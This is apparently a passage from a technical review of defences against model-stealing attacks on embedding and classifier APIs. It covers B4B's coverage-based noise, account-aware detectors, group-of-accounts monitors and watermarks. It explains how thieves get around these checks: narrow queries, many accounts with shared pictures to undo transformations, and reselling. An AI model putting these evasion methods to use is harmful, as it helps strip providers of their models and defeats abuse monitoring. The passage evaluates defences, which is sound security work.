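It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the noise. An account with 50,000 ImageNet queries had not reached 80% coverage, so its σ was still below 1. Yet the thief did about as badly on CIFAR10 as under uniform noise with a σ of 10, where SA was 36.32%. The affine transformation may have made the vectors harder for a network to learn, even though a pure rotation shouldn't. Dubiński and colleagues don't report a theft against the noise alone or the transformation alone.

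These settings would do little against a theft that takes few queries. Each query can fill only one bucket, so 2,500 queries can fill at most 61% of them, which limits σ to 0.038. Uniform noise with a σ of 0.1 lowered the thief's score by less than 1 point on the same encoder. Liu and colleagues needed only 2,500 queries to copy their CIFAR10 encoder, so the provider of an encoder that small would have to set β much lower.

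### Customers with broad data and thieves with narrow aims

Coverage separates customers from thieves only if customers' data are narrower than the encoder's training data. Dubiński and colleagues state this assumption. For an encoder trained on CIFAR10, they expect customers to submit images of handwritten digits or clothing.

Dubiński and colleagues' own measurements show where the assumption fails. On a CIFAR10 encoder, STL10 and CIFAR10 pictures both covered more of the embedding space than pictures of clothing or house numbers. But classifying STL10 pictures is an ordinary use of such an encoder, and Sha and colleagues chose it as their customer's task. On the ImageNet encoder, pictures of 118 dog breeds covered more of the space than CIFAR10 and less than the full ImageNet collection. Dubiński and colleagues take this as a sign that a customer classifying dog breeds would still get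 clean vectors, but they don't report the accuracy such a customer would get.

Lowering β perturbs thieves' embeddings sooner but also affects more customers. With β at 0.3 instead of 0.8, customers with CIFAR10 pictures lost 2.3 points. Reducing α to 0.1 cut the loss to 0.2 points, but the provider has to find such settings by trial and error for its own encoder and customers.

Search customers are probably the most likely to be mistaken for thieves. A company that indexes a general news archive wants vectors for every subject the archive covers. An honest search company could even send the same web passages that Tamber and colleagues used to steal encoders.

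A provider can reduce the harm from such mistakes by using a penalty other than noise. Dubiński and colleagues suggest higher prices, compulsory waiting times or computing puzzles for accounts with high coverage. *BESA* also mentions refusing service. A customer with broad data might accept a higher price more readily than damaged vectors.

The reverse mistake is to treat a thief as a customer. A company that only wants to stop paying for traffic-sign vectors doesn't need to copy everything the encoder can do. It can send only images of traffic signs, which keeps its coverage low, and use the nearly clean vectors it receives to train a copy that handles them. The private transformation won't stop the company, because it uses only one account.

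Dziedzic and colleagues' results suggest that narrow thefts work well. They used 50,000 CIFAR10 pictures to copy what appears to be the same public SimSiam encoder, with no defence in place. The copy scored 75.7% on CIFAR10, compared with 65.2% for their best copy from the same number of ImageNet pictures. It scored only 27.3% on STL10. CIFAR10 pictures cover less than 30% of B4B's buckets, so B4B would have added noise with a σ of at most 0.0002 to this thief's vectors.

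### Thieves with many accounts

An attacker can spread its queries across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its language model Claude, or about 670 per account. In B4B, 670 queries could fill at most 16% of the buckets, so the noise would be negligible and only the transformations would hinder the attacker.

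To pool vectors, the thief must send some of the same pictures from every account and learn how to convert one account's vectors into another's. Some transformations are easy to undo. Constant features have the same value in every vector, so the thief can spot and delete them. Shuffling moves the numbers without changing them, so a few shared pictures should reveal where each number went.

An affine transformation takes more work to recover. With 2,048 features and no noise, the thief needs at least 2,049 shared pictures to recover it exactly. An account that stopped at 2,500 queries to limit its noise would have only about 450 left for new pictures. Querying 50,000 new pictures would therefore take roughly 110 accounts and 275,000 queries. At Clarifai's price, the bill would rise from $160 to $880, and noise would push it higher. This is a real obstacle, but $880 is still little compared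 with the cost of training a large encoder.

Dubiński and colleagues tested a thief with a less efficient method, which used 10,000 shared pictures per account. Two accounts with 50,000 queries each produced a copy with 39.56% accuracy on CIFAR10, and six accounts with 16,700 each produced one with 26.62%. They add that ten accounts would leave the thief no usable data. With 100,000 queries split among ten accounts, each account would use all 10,000 of its queries on shared pictures. A thief who needed fewer shared pictures could use more accounts before running out of usable data.

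*I Can Still Steal Your Encoder* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that gets past all three parts of B4B and produces copies that perform almost as well as the original.

### Account-based defences for classifiers

Classifier APIs have had more success with this approach. *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defense that stores each account's latest queries, usually 64. It groups the queries by predicted label and compares each group's average and spread with those of the training pictures with the same label. If the total difference is too large, the API returns a random label.

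The customers' accuracy fell by at most 0.09 points across five classifiers, while nearly every copy did little better than guessing. On CIFAR10, the accuracy of one attack's copy dropped from 87.11% to 10.29%, and the accuracy of a copy from another attack, which uses only the top label, dropped from 89.01% to 10.86%.

Mei and colleagues assume that honest users' queries resemble the classifier's training data more than a thief's do. This is reasonable for a classifier, since someone who pays for a traffic-sign classifier will send it traffic signs. For an encoder, the reverse may be true. In the B4B test, the thief sent ImageNet pictures to an encoder trained on ImageNet, while honest customers sent pictures of house numbers and clothing. A detector based on this assumption would have flagged the customers instead of the thief. Their method also needs predicted labels, which an encoder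 doesn't produce.

Even for classifiers, a thief with suitable pictures can get around the defence by training the copy only on those. When the thief mixed 5,000 pictures like the CIFAR10 training data with nine times as many others, the defence cut the copy's accuracy from 89.27% to 25.88%. A copy trained on the 5,000 alone reached 70.77%.

### Finding groups of accounts

Recent detectors look at many accounts together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* compares a window of 1,500 language-model queries with past honest traffic. The detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of honest windows and caught every window that contained only a thief's queries. When thieves sent 5% of the queries in a window, it caught 59% of those windows. An alarm covers the whole window, so the provider still has to work out which accounts to perturb.

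In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tried the same test on real chat traffic, where it raised false alarms in 11.6% of weeks. Honest users also send similar queries, for example when many students ask about the same homework. When Khilar simulated thefts spread over 50 accounts, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost none. Khilar's own detectors, which look for groups of accounts with unusually similar queries, caught 86–100% of the simplest thefts at a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

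One of these detectors also flagged an honest customer who used ten accounts to test the language model on a standard set of maths problems about as often as it flagged a thief. No detector worked well when thieves held 2.5% of the accounts or fewer, and 50 accounts would be a far smaller share than that at a large provider.

The hardest thief to find may be a reseller. Khilar cites a campaign that forwarded almost 300,000 requests from real customers through 5,380 accounts in ten days, or about six per account per day. If the forwarded requests look like other customers' requests, a monitor that sees only the queries can't tell them apart. A reseller of embeddings could likewise keep a copy of every vector it passed on. Nobody seems to have tested these group detectors on an embedding API, although they work by turning text queries into vectors.

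Newer research on embedding APIs has focused more on proving theft afterward. *From Essence to Defense* (2025) and *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service* (2026) both propose watermarks for this purpose. The provider must query a suspected copy to check for a watermark, so a copy that the thief uses only privately is unlikely to be tested.
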